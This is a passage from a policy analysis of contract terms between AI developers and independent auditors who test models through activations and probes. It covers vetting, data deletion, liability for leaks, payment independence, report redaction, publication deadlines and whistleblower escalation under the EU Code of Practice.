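The developer should also have to announce any change to the model during the audit and for an agreed period afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For findings from a probe, one condition should be that the deployed model still uses the tested checkpoint.

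### Vetting and independence

The Code requires signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. This requirement clearly covers an auditor who works with an unreleased model on the developer's premises. It makes less sense for an auditor who receives only rounded scores from a public model, and extensive checks could take up much of the time available for a short audit.

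Developers also want to keep out people who might join a competitor, while auditors fear that vetting will exclude critics. Under the Implementing Regulation, a developer may send reasoned objections to an expert's appointment, but the Commission decides. A private contract could similarly let the developer object on listed grounds, such as a failed security check or a financial conflict, and send disputes to an arbitrator both sides chose beforehand. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

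### Retention and deletion

Developers want auditors to delete activations quickly because stolen files may become more useful as extraction methods improve, but auditors need to keep enough evidence to defend their findings. Both can get most of what they want if the auditor deletes the raw activations and the developer keeps the checkpoint, since rerunning the same transcripts on it will reproduce the activations almost exactly.

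A reasonable contract might require the auditor to delete raw activations, including backups, within 30 days of the final report, and the developer to preserve the checkpoint and its serving software for two years. The auditor would keep the transcripts, labels, scores and a cryptographic hash of the deleted files. If someone challenged the result, a second auditor could repeat the test on the preserved checkpoint. Without that checkpoint, no one could regenerate the deleted activations to verify the result.

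The contract also has to cover anything made from the activations. A probe contains only a list of weights for one layer, so the auditor can usually keep it without much risk. But both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the developer's model, so it should stay on the developer's systems. A clause that mentions only "activations" would not make that clear.

The contract should also limit what the developer records. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Measure 3.5 also prohibits training on post-release evaluators' tests without such permission. An auditor should not give this permission in the contract's small print. The contract can still allow security logs that leave out the prompts and probes.

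### Liability for leaks

A developer may ask the auditor to accept unlimited liability for a leak, since the model could be worth billions of dollars. Most auditors could not pay a claim that large, so unlimited liability would give the developer little compensation and would keep small non-profits out of the market.

A more workable approach is to cap liability for ordinary negligence at the amount the auditor can insure, and remove the cap for deliberate theft or sale. The cap could also depend on the data. An auditor who holds rounded scores should carry much less liability than one who holds the activations from every layer for every token. This gives the auditor a reason to request less data and the developer a reason to offer safer formats. But insurance may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies,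 so an auditor should check for exclusions before signing.

The contract should also say who has to prove where a leak came from. The developer has the same activations, or can reproduce them, so finding them online does not prove that they leaked from the auditor. The auditor should be liable only if there is evidence of a breach on its side, and it should have to keep access records that would reveal one.

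### Payment

The Code's definition of an independent external evaluator excludes anyone who depends financially on the developer, but sets no threshold for dependence. A single fee probably does not make a large auditor dependent, but a contract that provides most of a small auditor's income might. Auditors can make this easier to judge by publishing the fee, or at least its share of their annual income.

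The developer should pay the auditor's fees on fixed dates, regardless of the result or its opinion of the report. Computing power needs a separate budget, because a developer could otherwise restrict a test by letting the credits run out. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could, for example, pay in advance into a shared fund that an independent body distributes. Auditors would then be less likely to lose the next contract for writing a harsh report.

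### Review, redaction and delay

Developers have good reasons to see a report before publication. It may contain factual errors, reveal an architecture that competitors don't know about, or describe a weakness that attackers could use before engineers fix it. Auditors object that developers can use a right of review to soften conclusions or delay bad news until after a release. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the auditor's conclusions from company influence.

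For activation tests, the contract can reduce disputes by listing what the developer may and may not remove:

| The developer may redact | The developer may not redact |
|---|---|
| Layer numbers and the width of activations | Whether the auditor had read or write access |
| Raw activations, probe weights and steering directions | The number of transcripts, alarms and confirmed cases |
| Steps that would help someone defeat a safeguard | The existence and seriousness of the weakness |
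| Details of training data and architecture | The results of the controls |
| Names of employees | Requests that the developer refused, in general terms |

California's SB 53 is a good model for explaining redactions, although it applies to developers' own publications. It requires a company that removes material to describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An audit contract could require the same and let the auditor say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. The unredacted report could go to the company's board and, where the law allows, a regulator.

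Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer's disclosure procedure also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases such as a serious increase in risk. This limit applies to evaluators who test models after release. For evaluations before release, the Code protects evaluators' control over publication but sets no such deadline, so the contract should include the same limit. Even then, an auditor who finishes on the day of release might have to wait about six weeks to publish while the public uses the model. The auditor should therefore be able to publish a short statement on release day that the audit is complete and the full findings will follow.

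### Refused requests and escalation

The contract should give the auditor the right to report refused requests, as Transluce's pilot with OpenAI does. Developers may worry that a list of refusals will make sensible security decisions look like concealment, so the contract can also give them space in the report to explain each refusal.

In the EU, auditors should also be able to tell the AI Office directly what access they had. Measure 7.3 already lets a signatory arrange this for its external evaluators. Auditors should ask for this option because they know better than the developer whether the access was sufficient, and they can explain which tests they had to abandon.

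The contract should name who receives serious findings at each stage of escalation and set deadlines. The auditor might first report to the developer's head of safety, then to the board after five business days, or to both immediately if a dangerous model is about to be deployed. A confidentiality clause should never prevent the auditor from reporting to a public authority. In 2025, the leaders of the Code's drafting called for a dedicated whistleblowing channel at the AI Office, and according to Mätzler the office has since opened a whistleblower tool. The contract should expressly permit the auditor's staff to use it.

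Auditors also need protection from retaliation. Under Measure 3.5, signatories may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their testing or publications if the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. Like the limit on delay, this protection is part of the rules for testing after release, so a contract for earlier tests should adopt it. The contract should also bar the developer from suspending the auditor's accounts because of a finding. The developer could still cut off access during a genuine security emergency, but it would have to give written reasons and restore the lost testing time afterwards.
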